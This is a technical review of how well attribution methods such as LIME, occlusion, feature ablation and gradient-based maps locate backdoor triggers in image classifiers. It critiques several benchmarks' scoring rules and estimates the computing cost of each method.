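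The researchers added these checks after a simpler version failed. That version penalised each synthesised trigger according to its distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, most of the triggers it found were too weak to activate the backdoor, so training the model to ignore them achieved little.

The full method seems to work well on the researchers' own measures. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the effective patterns and the original trigger fell from 3,979 to 23, and every effective pattern now overlapped the trigger with an IoU above 0.3. Only 63 of 1,000 searches found an effective pattern.

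However, the researchers used different search settings for the two networks. For the new network, Neural Cleanse penalised the size of the mask more than 1,000 times as heavily and ran for three passes through the data instead of ten. They say they chose the settings that worked best for each. Still, a heavier penalty favours small patterns, which could account for some of the fall in distance.

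The overlap rule has a more basic limit. Suppose the network responds to just three pixels of the nine-pixel square. The search rejects those pixels because they make up a third of the original trigger, so the network never learns to ignore them. The later check wouldn't catch them either, because their IoU of 0.33 counts as a success. The training removes triggers elsewhere in the picture, but it does nothing about a network that needs only part of the original, in which case the mask would be the wrong ground truth.

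Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on GTSRB. Ya and colleagues say this happened because their method resembles adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist patterns designed to fool it and often lowers accuracy. They don't consider the loss a problem, since people will use the networks only to test explanations. But an attacker could hardly hand over a network that had lost 13 percentage points of accuracy, so these networks are less like the ones a customer would need to inspect.

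The following table compares the average IoU under the new scoring rule in the three experiments. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation share a row because their published scores are identical.

| Method | Ordinary training, original trigger | Ordinary training, synthesised triggers | New training, original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
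| Feature ablation | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Plain gradients, guided backpropagation | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the new training, LIME ranked first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on all eight networks, and the gradient methods scored far lower. The order was almost the same for ordinary backdoors once the scoring was corrected, so the change in ranking came almost entirely from the corrected scoring rather than the new training.

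Ya and colleagues also asked ten people to grade maps for ten GTSRB pictures, and the resulting ranking matched theirs exactly. This agreement is limited as extra evidence, because a person who sees a white patch on a traffic sign will probably prefer the map that covers the patch, and IoU also measures how well the map covers it.

### Two doubts about the backward scores

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation have the same score in every corrected test, to four decimal places where the researchers report that many. Under the old rule their scores differed, at 0.306 and 0.434 for the square in the corner on CIFAR-10. The two methods treat negative signals differently at every ReLU, so they could hardly pick equally good pixels on every network by chance. Most likely, the program computed the same map twice. If so, the corrected results don't measure one of the two methods, probably guided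 backpropagation, which had the highest IoU on small triggers in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

Grad-CAM's scores are also odd. With the new training and the square trigger, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM both scored 0.009 on GTSRB, wherever the trigger was. A method that marks the entire image gets the same score, 9/1,024. This could happen if Grad-CAM's final ReLU set the whole map to zero, leaving every pixel tied for the highest value.

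Grad-CAM could not have done well in this test because each cell of its grid covers 64 pixels of a 32-pixel-wide image. Even if it chose the right cell every time, nine pixels picked at random from that cell would give an IoU of only about 0.08. The backward family's low average therefore comes from one method whose grid is too coarse for these images, another that multiplies its map by the first one's, and two that may be the same method counted twice. The plain gradient's score of 0.24 is the fairest one to compare with the forward methods, and it is still well below feature ablation's 0.56.

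### Does a known size favour LIME?

The new scoring rule uses the number of pixels in the trigger, which someone inspecting a suspicious picture wouldn't know. Ya and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with Otsu's method, which needs no information about the trigger. It picks the cut-off that best separates each map's values into a high group and a low group. LIME came first for every trigger on both datasets, and occlusion and feature ablation again took the next two places, tying on CIFAR-10. The problem with the fixed threshold was that it applied the same cut-off to every map.

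Knowing M probably helps occlusion more than LIME. An occlusion map often shows a blob that is larger than the trigger and brightest in the middle, and keeping only the M highest pixels removes the excess. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. If the trigger lay inside a superpixel of 30 pixels, all 30 would tie, and picking nine of them at random would give an IoU of about 0.18. LIME can therefore score 0.98 only when its regions already fit the trigger.

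Feature ablation's scores depend on the fit even more visibly. Ya and colleagues tested squares of three sizes in the corner:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 4×4 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5×5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

A 4×4 trigger should not be inherently twice as easy to find as a 3×3 one, and the gap in scores probably arises because the researchers divided the images into a grid of 4×4-pixel cells. In an image 32 pixels wide, a 4×4 trigger in the corner fills exactly one cell of such a grid. A 3×3 trigger would share the cell with seven ordinary pixels, and picking nine of the 16 pixels at random gives an IoU of about 0.4, close to the published scores. On GTSRB, feature ablation even beat LIME on the 4×4 trigger, by 1.00 to 0.99.

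### White patches

The triggers in the main tests were white shapes that stood out sharply enough from the photographs to form their own superpixels. Changing the shape made little difference to LIME, which scored at least 0.97 on a square, a triangle and a pencil-like pattern, each made of nine white pixels. These comparisons did not measure the effect of contrast.

Ya and colleagues trained networks with a partly transparent patch and with a patch that adds to the pixel values beneath it, but they used these networks to measure trigger generalisation and published no attribution scores for them. Apart from plain white shapes, the study reports attribution scores only for the synthesised triggers, and LIME lost its lead on those. LIME also did much worse on varied shapes than on coloured squares in Lin and colleagues' experiments, although the old scoring rule may have caused part of that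 difference.

The high contrast probably favours LIME specifically. It matters less for comparing the two families, because occlusion and feature ablation don't follow colour boundaries and still did much better than the gradient methods on both the synthesised and the white triggers.

### From 32 pixels to larger pictures

The reversal would probably be smaller on larger pictures. Under the old rule, LIME's IoU averaged 0.05 on the 32-pixel pictures but ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 on the ImageNet networks of Lin and colleagues. The old rule thus lowered LIME's scores much less at the larger size, possibly because its first step, a slight blur, can smear a three-pixel patch into its surroundings but barely affects one 20 pixels wide.

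Small triggers also make the scoring much stricter. If a method marks a region of the right size and shape but one pixel too high and one pixel too far left, the IoU is 0.29 for a 3×3 trigger and 0.82 for a 20×20 trigger. This probably hurts gradient methods most, because they tend to highlight edges and can give a high score to the pixel just outside the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's IoU was 0.21, 0.29 and 0.38 for squares three, four and five pixels wide. On GTSRB, it was about 0.34 at all three sizes.

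Grad-CAM should gain more than any other method. On ResNet-50 with 224-pixel images, it often covered the whole trigger, so its score of zero on CIFAR-10 is due to the image size. The forward methods' lead of 0.76 to 0.18 would therefore probably be smaller on ImageNet images, where the two families tied on small triggers under the old rule. Rescoring the maps from those 36 networks with the M highest pixels would show how much of the lead remains.

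## Do later benchmarks agree?

Later benchmarks mostly agree about which family is better, but not about which method is best. Casper and colleagues also tested both families on backdoored networks, and forward methods again did better overall. This time occlusion came first, and LIME was only slightly better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat that filter. Other recent benchmarks tested only backward methods or had no triggers, so they help explain these results but can't show which family locates triggers better.

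### Sixteen methods on the same patches

Casper and colleagues planted four patch triggers in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. The patches showed a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch was 64×64 pixels, had blurred edges and could appear anywhere in the picture. They stamped 100 pictures and ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a free software library.

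Six were forward methods: occlusion, feature ablation, LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling, and feature permutation, which fills a region with pixels from other pictures. Casper and colleagues count ten backward methods but name only nine. Five of these are plain gradients, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The other four work as follows:

- Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
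- GradientSHAP averages gradients between the picture and randomly chosen baselines.
- Deconvolution blocks negative signals on the way back, like guided backpropagation, but ignores which ReLUs were off.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels.

The score was the Pearson correlation between the attribution map a and the trigger mask M:

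r = Σ (a_p − ā)(M_p − M̄) / √( Σ (a_p − ā)² · Σ (M_p − M̄)² )

The sums run over all pixels p, and ā and M̄ are the averages of the map and the mask. A perfect map scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. This rule needs no box and no threshold, including one based on the trigger's size.

Casper and colleagues compared each method with the edge detector:

| Compared with the edge detector | Forward methods | Backward methods |
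|---|---|---|
| Consistently better | occlusion | none |
| Modestly better on average | feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME, Shapley value sampling | plain gradients |
| No improvement reported | KernelSHAP | the other nine |

On average, five of the six forward methods beat the edge detector, compared with one of the ten backward methods. The contrast is a little weaker than these counts suggest because several backward methods are similar. For example, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and input × gradient all multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its difference from a baseline, so they are likely to fail on the same images.

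KernelSHAP's result is probably due more to its settings than to the method itself. It estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley value sampling, so the two should produce the same map when given the same regions and enough samples.

Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion may not work as well on other flaws, because it is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. Their test can't measure how serious this is, since all the patches were the same size and each picture contained only one.

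### What an edge detector can find

An edge detector marks where brightness or colour changes sharply. One simple version, the Laplace filter, adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. In a grey area where every pixel is 0.5, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. On the straight edge of a white square against that grey, a white pixel (value 1) has three white neighbours and one grey one, so the result is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. Ignoring the sign gives a map that is bright along edges and dark elsewhere.

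The filter's only input is the picture, so it produces the same map whether the network is backdoored or clean, and whether the class is "tench" or "harvester". Any correlation between that map and the trigger mask comes from the trigger's appearance. If an attribution method scores no better than the filter, its score is no evidence that its maps reflect anything about the network.

Blurring the edges of the patches made them harder for the filter to detect, but the filter can still detect details inside them, such as a smiley face's eyes and mouth or a clownfish's stripes.

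Beating the filter is a weak test, but using correlation makes it harder for some methods to pass than for others. The table shows four invented maps for a 64×64 trigger in the middle of a 224×224 image. In each map, marked pixels have a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0.

| Pixels marked | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The trigger and a 16-pixel margin around it | 0.44 | 0.63 |
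| A random tenth of the trigger's pixels | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A one-pixel outline of the trigger | 0.06 | 0.24 |

A person would spot the trigger in any of these maps. The third and fourth mark no pixels outside the trigger, yet they score much lower than the second, which marks more pixels outside the trigger than inside it. Gradient maps tend to look like the third and fourth, while occlusion maps look more like the second. Some of occlusion's lead could therefore come from the smoothness of its maps, and blurring the gradient maps before scoring them would have been a useful check.

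On the project's website, Casper and colleagues describe the score differently, as the average distance between the map and the mask. This measure has a worse problem, because a completely blank map can score better on it than a map that correlates perfectly with the mask. The blank map is wrong only on the trigger, so its average distance is 0.082. A map with 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else correlates perfectly, but its average distance is 0.092. Occlusion stood out on this measure too, so its first place doesn't depend on using correlation as the score.

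### The same watermark in three networks

Running the same attribution method on a second network, trained on data where the pattern doesn't help predict the label, is a stricter control than an edge detector. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience*, using a watermark instead of a backdoor trigger. They trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 pictures, some of which had a translucent white logo with text added. The watermark was a clue to the label in the "confounded" training set, but was equally common on cats and dogs in the "balanced" set.

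The table shows how well the networks did on three kinds of test pictures. The score is the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training set | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
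| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network relied on the watermark, because its score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped being a clue. A good attribution method should therefore assign the watermark much more importance in the first network than in the second.

To measure this, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of any pixel in the picture:

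RIW = (average |a_p| inside the watermark) / (average |a_p| over the whole picture)

The watermark covers 12% of the picture, so the ratio could reach about 8.3 if all the importance fell on it. It was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it wasn't, however the researchers trained the network. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the attribution method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced set explained only 2% to 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of a Laplace filter.

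Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow salience, or how much something stands out in the picture. The evidence is strong, although two of the three networks are imperfect controls. The network trained without watermarks did worse when they appeared, so they affected its output and a map could correctly highlight them. As the researchers point out, the balanced network may have learned to detect the watermark to correct for it. A map could then correctly highlight the watermark in all three networks and still be useless for telling which one uses it as a clue.

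The watermark was also a much weaker clue than a backdoor trigger, which changes the label almost every time. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers made many animal pictures darker and many vehicle pictures lighter. The resulting network relied heavily on lightness, as shown by the fall in its score from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped being a clue. But for four of the five attribution methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was.

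The five methods were deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP. All are backward methods, so the study doesn't show whether occlusion or LIME has the same problem. Occlusion may be less prone to it, because it gives a bright patch no importance if covering the patch leaves the output unchanged.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks learned about equally well, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. This is probably because these methods compared the picture with a baseline of all zeros, which is black under normal coding and white under reversed coding, and a white watermark hardly differs from a white baseline.

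The salience result also raises the question of whether the tests on white squares overrate attribution methods. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks may do this when the correct answer stands out visually, and they call for tests in which it blends into the background.

### Blended and invisible triggers

Yang and colleagues had already built a benchmark with less conspicuous triggers, called BackX. Its main trigger is a pattern v that they blend into the picture:

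x′ = α·v + (1 − α)·x, inside the trigger mask

The pattern is fully opaque when α is 1 and barely visible when α is 0.1. The backdoor worked on at least 98.7% of pictures at every visibility tested. The tests also included ISSBA, an attack in which a neural network creates a different invisible pattern for each picture.

To score a map, they take the k% of pixels with the highest attributions and calculate the trigger recall, the share of the trigger that those pixels cover:

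TR = |top k% ∩ trigger| / |trigger|

If the top k% contains exactly as many pixels as the trigger, the recall (TR) gives the same information as the corrected IoU of Ya and colleagues, since IoU = TR / (2 − TR). A recall of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33. Yang and colleagues also replace the top pixels with those from the clean picture, then check whether the model still predicts the target label and how far the logits return to their clean values.

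BackX compares nine methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, three of its variants, and FullGrad, which extends Grad-CAM's approach by including gradients of the network's bias terms. It leaves out occlusion and LIME because the researchers consider such methods unreliable and computationally demanding, so its results can't show how the two families compare.

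Yang and colleagues recommend "fine-grained perturbation-based attribution methods" for defending against backdoors. They seem to mean SmoothGrad and AGI (a variant of integrated gradients), not forward methods, since they tested no forward methods. SmoothGrad and AGI both compute gradients on slightly altered copies of the picture, and they were the best at locating important pixels.

The benchmark is more useful for choosing settings. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided Grad-CAM all did better with absolute values on all three datasets. This may explain why plain gradients were the only backward method to beat the edge detector on average in the test by Casper and colleagues. Captum returns absolute values for plain gradients by default but signed values for its other gradient methods, and positive and negative values inside the trigger cancel out in a correlation.

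Explaining the logit instead of the probability improved trigger recall for gradient methods and for integrated gradients and its variants. Grad-CAM generally did better with probabilities. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew, so the choice should matter more for ten classes than for ImageNet's 1,000. The paper is inconsistent about the settings behind its final results, with integrated gradients explaining logits in the main text but probabilities in the appendix.

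Methods that score individual pixels generally beat Grad-CAM on the blended triggers, as expected given Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Guided Grad-CAM also did considerably better than Grad-CAM on every dataset, as it had on Lin and colleagues' opaque triggers.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the other methods was smaller on the invisible ISSBA triggers, but perhaps only because these triggers are fragile. On ImageNet, restoring randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable them, and Yang and colleagues dropped that test.

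Surprisingly, attribution methods were no better at locating more visible triggers, and were sometimes worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network needs little fine adjustment of its weights to respond to it. Saturation could also be responsible, since a small change to a strong trigger may not change the output. Varying the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% also made little difference.

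This finding is hard to reconcile with the salience study. If maps simply followed whatever stands out, opaque triggers should be the easiest to find. The two studies share only one standard method, integrated gradients, and Yang and colleagues trained a new network for each level of visibility, so more than the trigger's appearance changed. Salience probably has a large effect on some backward methods and much less on others, but no study here has tested enough of them on the same networks to show which.

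### Why occlusion leads in one test and LIME in another

Casper et al. and Ya et al. both ranked most forward methods above the gradient methods, but they disagreed about which forward method is best. Their tests differed in almost every way that affects LIME and occlusion.

| | Ya and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | LIME | occlusion |
| Main triggers | white shapes of nine pixels | multicoloured or green patches of 64×64 pixels |
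| Share of the picture | 0.9% | 8% |
| Edges | sharp | blurred |
| Position | corner or random | random |
| Score | IoU of the highest-scoring pixels | correlation over all pixels |

A single superpixel can fit a white square but is unlikely to fit a striped clownfish with a blurred border. LIME would then split the trigger's effect among several superpixels, each with a smaller coefficient.

The software may matter even more. Captum's version of LIME doesn't create superpixels. Unless the user supplies regions, it treats every colour value of every pixel as a separate feature, which makes 150,528 features for a 224×224 picture. A regression can't reliably estimate that many coefficients from even a few thousand samples. Casper and colleagues write that they used the methods "off the shelf" and don't describe any regions, so LIME's modest result may be for a version without superpixels. KernelSHAP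 has the same default, which could also explain why it did so badly.

Occlusion doesn't depend on colour boundaries, so blurred edges hardly affect it. It also tolerates larger placement errors when the trigger is larger. With a trigger 64 pixels wide, a window can be a dozen pixels off and still cover most of the area it should. With a trigger three pixels wide, a three-pixel window placed one pixel too high and one pixel too far left covers only four of the nine pixels. The scoring also favours occlusion, because a smooth blob over the trigger can get a high correlation even when it spills over the trigger's edges.

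Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, though. Lin and colleagues found that occlusion did badly on 60×60 triggers at random positions, with an average recovering rate of only 0.26. Casper and colleagues also placed their patches at random positions and made them only slightly larger, yet occlusion ranked first.

The most likely reason is the patches' content. Lin and colleagues used plain grey squares for this test, so a fragment left uncovered may have been enough to keep the backdoor working. A smiley face has distinct parts, and random colour changes and added noise may have pushed the network to recognise the face as a whole. In that case, covering an eye and half the mouth could lower the score noticeably. Filling the covered area with grey would also have left a grey square unchanged, but not a smiley face. Different occlusion window widths could have produced the same difference,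 but neither paper reports them.

A small experiment could test these explanations. Someone could run LIME twice on one backdoored network with a clownfish trigger, once with superpixels and once with Captum's default, and score all the maps with both correlation and IoU. If LIME with superpixels scored as well as occlusion, software settings would explain most of the disagreement between the studies.

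### What changes on vision transformers

All these trigger tests used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, often 16 or 32 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A mechanism called attention then combines information across tokens. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forward and backward methods on backdoored vision transformers yet. Two recent benchmarks compare both families on transformers, but with ordinary pictures.

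In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight networks, seven of them transformer variants. The forward methods were occlusion, LIME and RISE, which covers the picture with many random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. They found that method rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers.

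They found another case in which the result depended on the scoring rule. Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++ located objects best on most networks when the correct answer was a box around the object. But scoring against a pixel-level mask showed that these high scores came mostly from the box test being too easy, not from accurate localisation. An object that fills most of the picture is hard to miss, but a small trigger is a much stricter test, so Grad-CAM's success with boxes is no reason to expect it to find one.

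At a 2026 workshop, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared occlusion with ten backward methods on three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer called ViT-Base, and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They didn't test LIME. One of their measures, insertion, reveals the pixels of a picture in order of attribution and records how quickly the network's confidence returns. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these scores for ImageNet pictures:

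| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradients | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Occlusion scored below guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 but above it on both transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. This is probably because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it passes the signal back through ReLUs, and these transformers use a smoother function instead. Without ReLUs, guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient, which matches their identical scores on both transformers.

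The same thing can happen by accident on a convolutional network. Some software applies the guided rule only to ReLUs defined as separate layers and misses those written as function calls. This could explain why Ya and colleagues got identical scores for plain gradients and guided backpropagation.

Occlusion's low insertion scores are consistent with its success on triggers. Kowsar and colleagues used a 10×10 window, which covers only a small part of a dog or a car, and the rest of the object may be enough for the model to give the same label. Occlusion's rank also varied with the type of image. On CLIP, it ranked seventh of the 11 methods for ImageNet but first overall on medical images.

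The combined rankings warrant some caution. Two of the six measures have identical values in every row of the ImageNet results, although the paper defines them differently, so the average rank counts one result twice. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 also differs between the paper (2.67) and the supplement (4.50).

The main change for triggers on a transformer would be that the network itself divides the picture into a grid. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a 20×20 trigger touches at least four of them and sometimes nine, depending on its position. Feature ablation could use the same grid, so that each step removes one whole token. A transformer can also process a picture with some tokens missing, so a forward method could delete a region without choosing a fill value. That would avoid the risk of missing a grey trigger because the fill is also grey, but a trigger spread over several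 tokens could still work after any one of them is removed.

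## How much more computing do forward methods need?

A plain gradient or Grad-CAM map takes about as much computing as two or three runs of the network, while a forward method often needs hundreds or thousands of runs. In a benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a Grad-CAM map took 0.03 seconds on average, a LIME map 1.5 seconds and an occlusion map 11 seconds. The difference matters mainly when checking a large collection of pictures rather than a single suspicious one.

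### Counting the runs

The basic gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass, or about twice as much if the software also computes gradients for the weights. The table counts one forward and one backward pass as a pair. Its formulas follow Sarpong and Commey's table of computing requirements, and most of the settings come from Kowsar and colleagues and *Playing the Network Backward*.

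| Method | What it needs | Example setting | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT | one pair | none | 1 pair |
| SmoothGrad | one pair per noisy copy | 25 to 50 copies | 25 to 50 pairs |
| Integrated gradients | one pair per step | 50 to 100 steps | 50 to 100 pairs |
| Feature ablation | one run per group | cells 20 pixels wide | 144 runs |
| Occlusion | one run per window position | 20-pixel window, stride 10 | 441 to 484 runs |
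| LIME | one run per sample | 1,000 samples | 1,000 runs |
| KernelSHAP | one run per sample | 80 superpixels | 2,208 runs |

Backward methods sometimes need more computing than forward ones. Kowsar and colleagues also tested a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, with 50 steps for each of 25 noisy copies. That takes 1,250 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with LIME's 1,000 forward passes.

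The count for occlusion depends on the width of the image W, the width of the window w and the stride s:

runs ≈ ((W − w)/s + 1)²

A 20-pixel window moved across a 224-pixel image with a stride of 10 has (224 − 20)/10 + 1 = 21.4 positions along each side. Rounding down gives 21² = 441 runs but leaves a four-pixel strip uncovered along the right and bottom edges. Adding a row and column of windows to cover the strip brings the total to 22² = 484 runs.

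The extra 43 runs are worth doing if the trigger might be in the bottom right corner. Without them, the best window covers only 256 of the 400 pixels in a 20×20 trigger there, and the other 144 might keep the backdoor working.

Halving the stride to 5 raises the number of runs nearly fourfold, to between 1,681 and 1,764, because the window now stops twice as often in both directions.

The difference in computing between forward and backward methods grows with picture size. If the picture is 448 pixels wide and the window and stride stay the same, occlusion needs about four times as many runs, and each run of a convolutional network needs about four times as much computing. Occlusion therefore needs about 16 times as much computing in total, while a plain gradient needs only four times as much.

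### Nine days for 10,000 pictures

Lin and colleagues timed their seven methods on an NVIDIA T4, a graphics processor (GPU) designed for data centres. All three forward methods took much longer than the four backward ones. Feature ablation was the slowest, at more than 75 seconds per picture on VGG16. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would take nearly nine days on one GPU.

This order is unexpected because feature ablation needs fewer runs than occlusion when the regions are the same size. The two methods must therefore have used quite different settings, which the README by yslin013 doesn't give either.

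Feature ablation may have used very small grid cells, given that it took 75 seconds. If one run of VGG16 took 10 milliseconds, which is only a guess, feature ablation would have made about 7,500 runs, enough for a grid of roughly 87×87 cells, each less than three pixels wide. Even at 50 milliseconds per run, the cells would be only about six pixels wide. With cells that small, a poor fit between the grid and the trigger could hardly explain why feature ablation did worse on moving triggers. More likely, covering one cell would have left most of the trigger visible, so the backdoor still worked. Slow software could also account for some of the time, so this estimate is a reason to check the grid setting rather than a firm conclusion.

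The backward methods differed very little in running time. Guided backpropagation was 0.01 seconds faster than plain gradients, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rule of blocking negative signals. This explanation seems doubtful, because a GPU normally takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Guided Grad-CAM took about as long as guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM together, as expected, since it multiplies their two maps.

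### Recent timings disagree about LIME and occlusion

Nishankar and colleagues averaged their times over eight networks and 1,000 pictures. The last column scales their figures up to 10,000 pictures.

| Method | One picture | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.027 s | 4.4 minutes |
| RISE | 0.67 s | 1.9 hours |
| LIME | 1.49 s | 4.1 hours |
| Occlusion | 11.01 s | 30.6 hours |

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a benchmark on remote-sensing images, found the opposite order for the two slowest methods, with LIME taking 28.63 seconds and occlusion 2.04. LIME was about 14 times slower than occlusion in this benchmark but about seven times faster in the other. Gradient methods took less than a second in both, so the gap between the families is much more reliable than the order within the forward family.

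Batching probably explains part of the disagreement. A GPU can process many pictures at once, and a single small picture leaves much of it idle. A forward method's altered copies don't depend on one another, so a program can run 484 of them through the network in eight batches of up to 64. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the GPU does it faster. In the timings by Nishankar and colleagues, LIME would have spent only 1.5 milliseconds on each of 1,000 samples, so it probably ran in batches or used far fewer.

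Batching also speeds up integrated gradients. *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports 0.099 seconds for integrated gradients on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, only about five times the 0.020 seconds for Grad-CAM++, although integrated gradients normally needs dozens of pairs of forward and backward passes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.586 milliseconds per step on ResNet-101, with batches of 64 on a faster GPU, an A100. At that rate, fifty steps would take about 0.08 seconds.

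Some benchmarks deliberately avoid batching. *FAME* (2026), a study that includes face recognition, ran every method sequentially because the existing software doesn't run in parallel. This treats the available programs equally, but it overstates how long methods with many independent runs need to take.

Computing time also depends on the network. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, timed single predictions on an ordinary 12-core processor without a GPU. ResNet-18 took 21 milliseconds and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 took 294. If an analyst ran the 484 occlusion windows one at a time on that machine, a map would take 10 seconds for ResNet-18 and 142 seconds for the transformer. The amount of arithmetic does not reliably predict speed. EfficientNet-B0, a network designed to be light, does less than a quarter of ResNet-18's arithmetic but took 37 milliseconds per picture.

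### What a finer search buys

Each improvement from a smaller stride takes more computing than the last. The next table assumes a 20×20 trigger and a 20×20 window. The IoU is for the best-placed window when the trigger is in the worst possible position between window positions, and the times are based on the ResNet-18 speed above.

| Stride | Runs | Worst-case IoU | Time without a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
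| 20 | 144 | 0.14 | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 484 | 0.39 | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 1,764 | 0.68 | 37 seconds |
| 2 | 10,609 | 0.82 | 3.7 minutes |
| 1 | 42,025 | 1.00 | 14.7 minutes |

Reducing the stride from 10 to 5 seems worthwhile. Reducing it further to 1 takes 24 times as many runs, and the extra precision is of little use to an analyst who only wants to know where to look.

The number of runs depends on the size of the trigger relative to the picture. Smaller triggers need more runs because a smaller window has more positions to cover. A 3×3 window that moves one pixel at a time across a 32-pixel picture needs 900 runs. A 20×20 window with a stride of 7 needs the same number on a 224-pixel picture, and its steps are about the same size relative to the window.

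A smaller window can also make the result worse. Suppose the trigger is 60×60 pixels and the analyst uses a 5×5 window with a stride of 5. The search takes about 2,025 runs, and each window hides at most 0.7% of the trigger. The map could be blank over the trigger if the remaining pixels are enough to keep the label, as the leftover pixels were in Lin and colleagues' AlexNet example. A 60×60 window with a stride of 30 needs only 49 runs, and in at least one position it would hide most or all of the trigger.

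An analyst who doesn't know the trigger's size can try several windows with little extra computing. With a stride of half the window's width, a 60-pixel window takes 49 runs, a 40-pixel window takes 121, and a 20-pixel window takes 484. All three together take 654 runs, about a third more than the smallest window alone.

### Searching only part of the picture

A coarse-to-fine search uses large windows to decide where to place small ones. For a 20×20 trigger in a 224-pixel picture, it could work like this:

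1. Slide a 60×60 window across the picture with a stride of 30, adding a last row and column flush with the edges. This takes 49 runs.
2. Keep the window that lowers the score most.
3. Slide a 20×20 window across that area alone, with a stride of 5. This takes 81 runs.

The total is 130 runs, compared with 1,764 for a full search at the same stride. Every 20×20 trigger fits inside at least one of the large windows, so the first stage can't split it. That stage can still fail if the picture contains two triggers far apart and either one is enough to activate the backdoor, because no single window would then lower the score.

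Grouping regions also reduces the computing needed for Shapley values, which would take 2^80 runs to compute exactly for 80 superpixels. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) describes a method that arranges the regions in a hierarchy. On 224-pixel pictures, O-Shap took 2.36 seconds with ResNet-18 and 2.55 seconds with the much deeper ResNet-101, while occlusion took 36 and 123 seconds. O-Shap's time barely changed between the two networks, which suggests that most of it goes to other work, such as dividing up the picture.

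If the analyst has the model's weights, they can use a gradient map to choose which areas to test with occlusion. For example, covering each of the map's ten brightest areas with windows of three sizes takes 30 runs, plus the equivalent of about three for the gradient. Occlusion then rules out areas that are bright only because they have sharp edges, since covering them won't change the label.

The gradient may miss the trigger, for example because of saturation, and then no candidate includes it. The analyst can usually tell, because none of the 30 runs lowers the score much, and can then run the full search. If the candidates include the trigger on three quarters of pictures, the average is 33 + 0.25 × 484 = 154 runs per picture, about a third of the number needed to search every picture fully.

 

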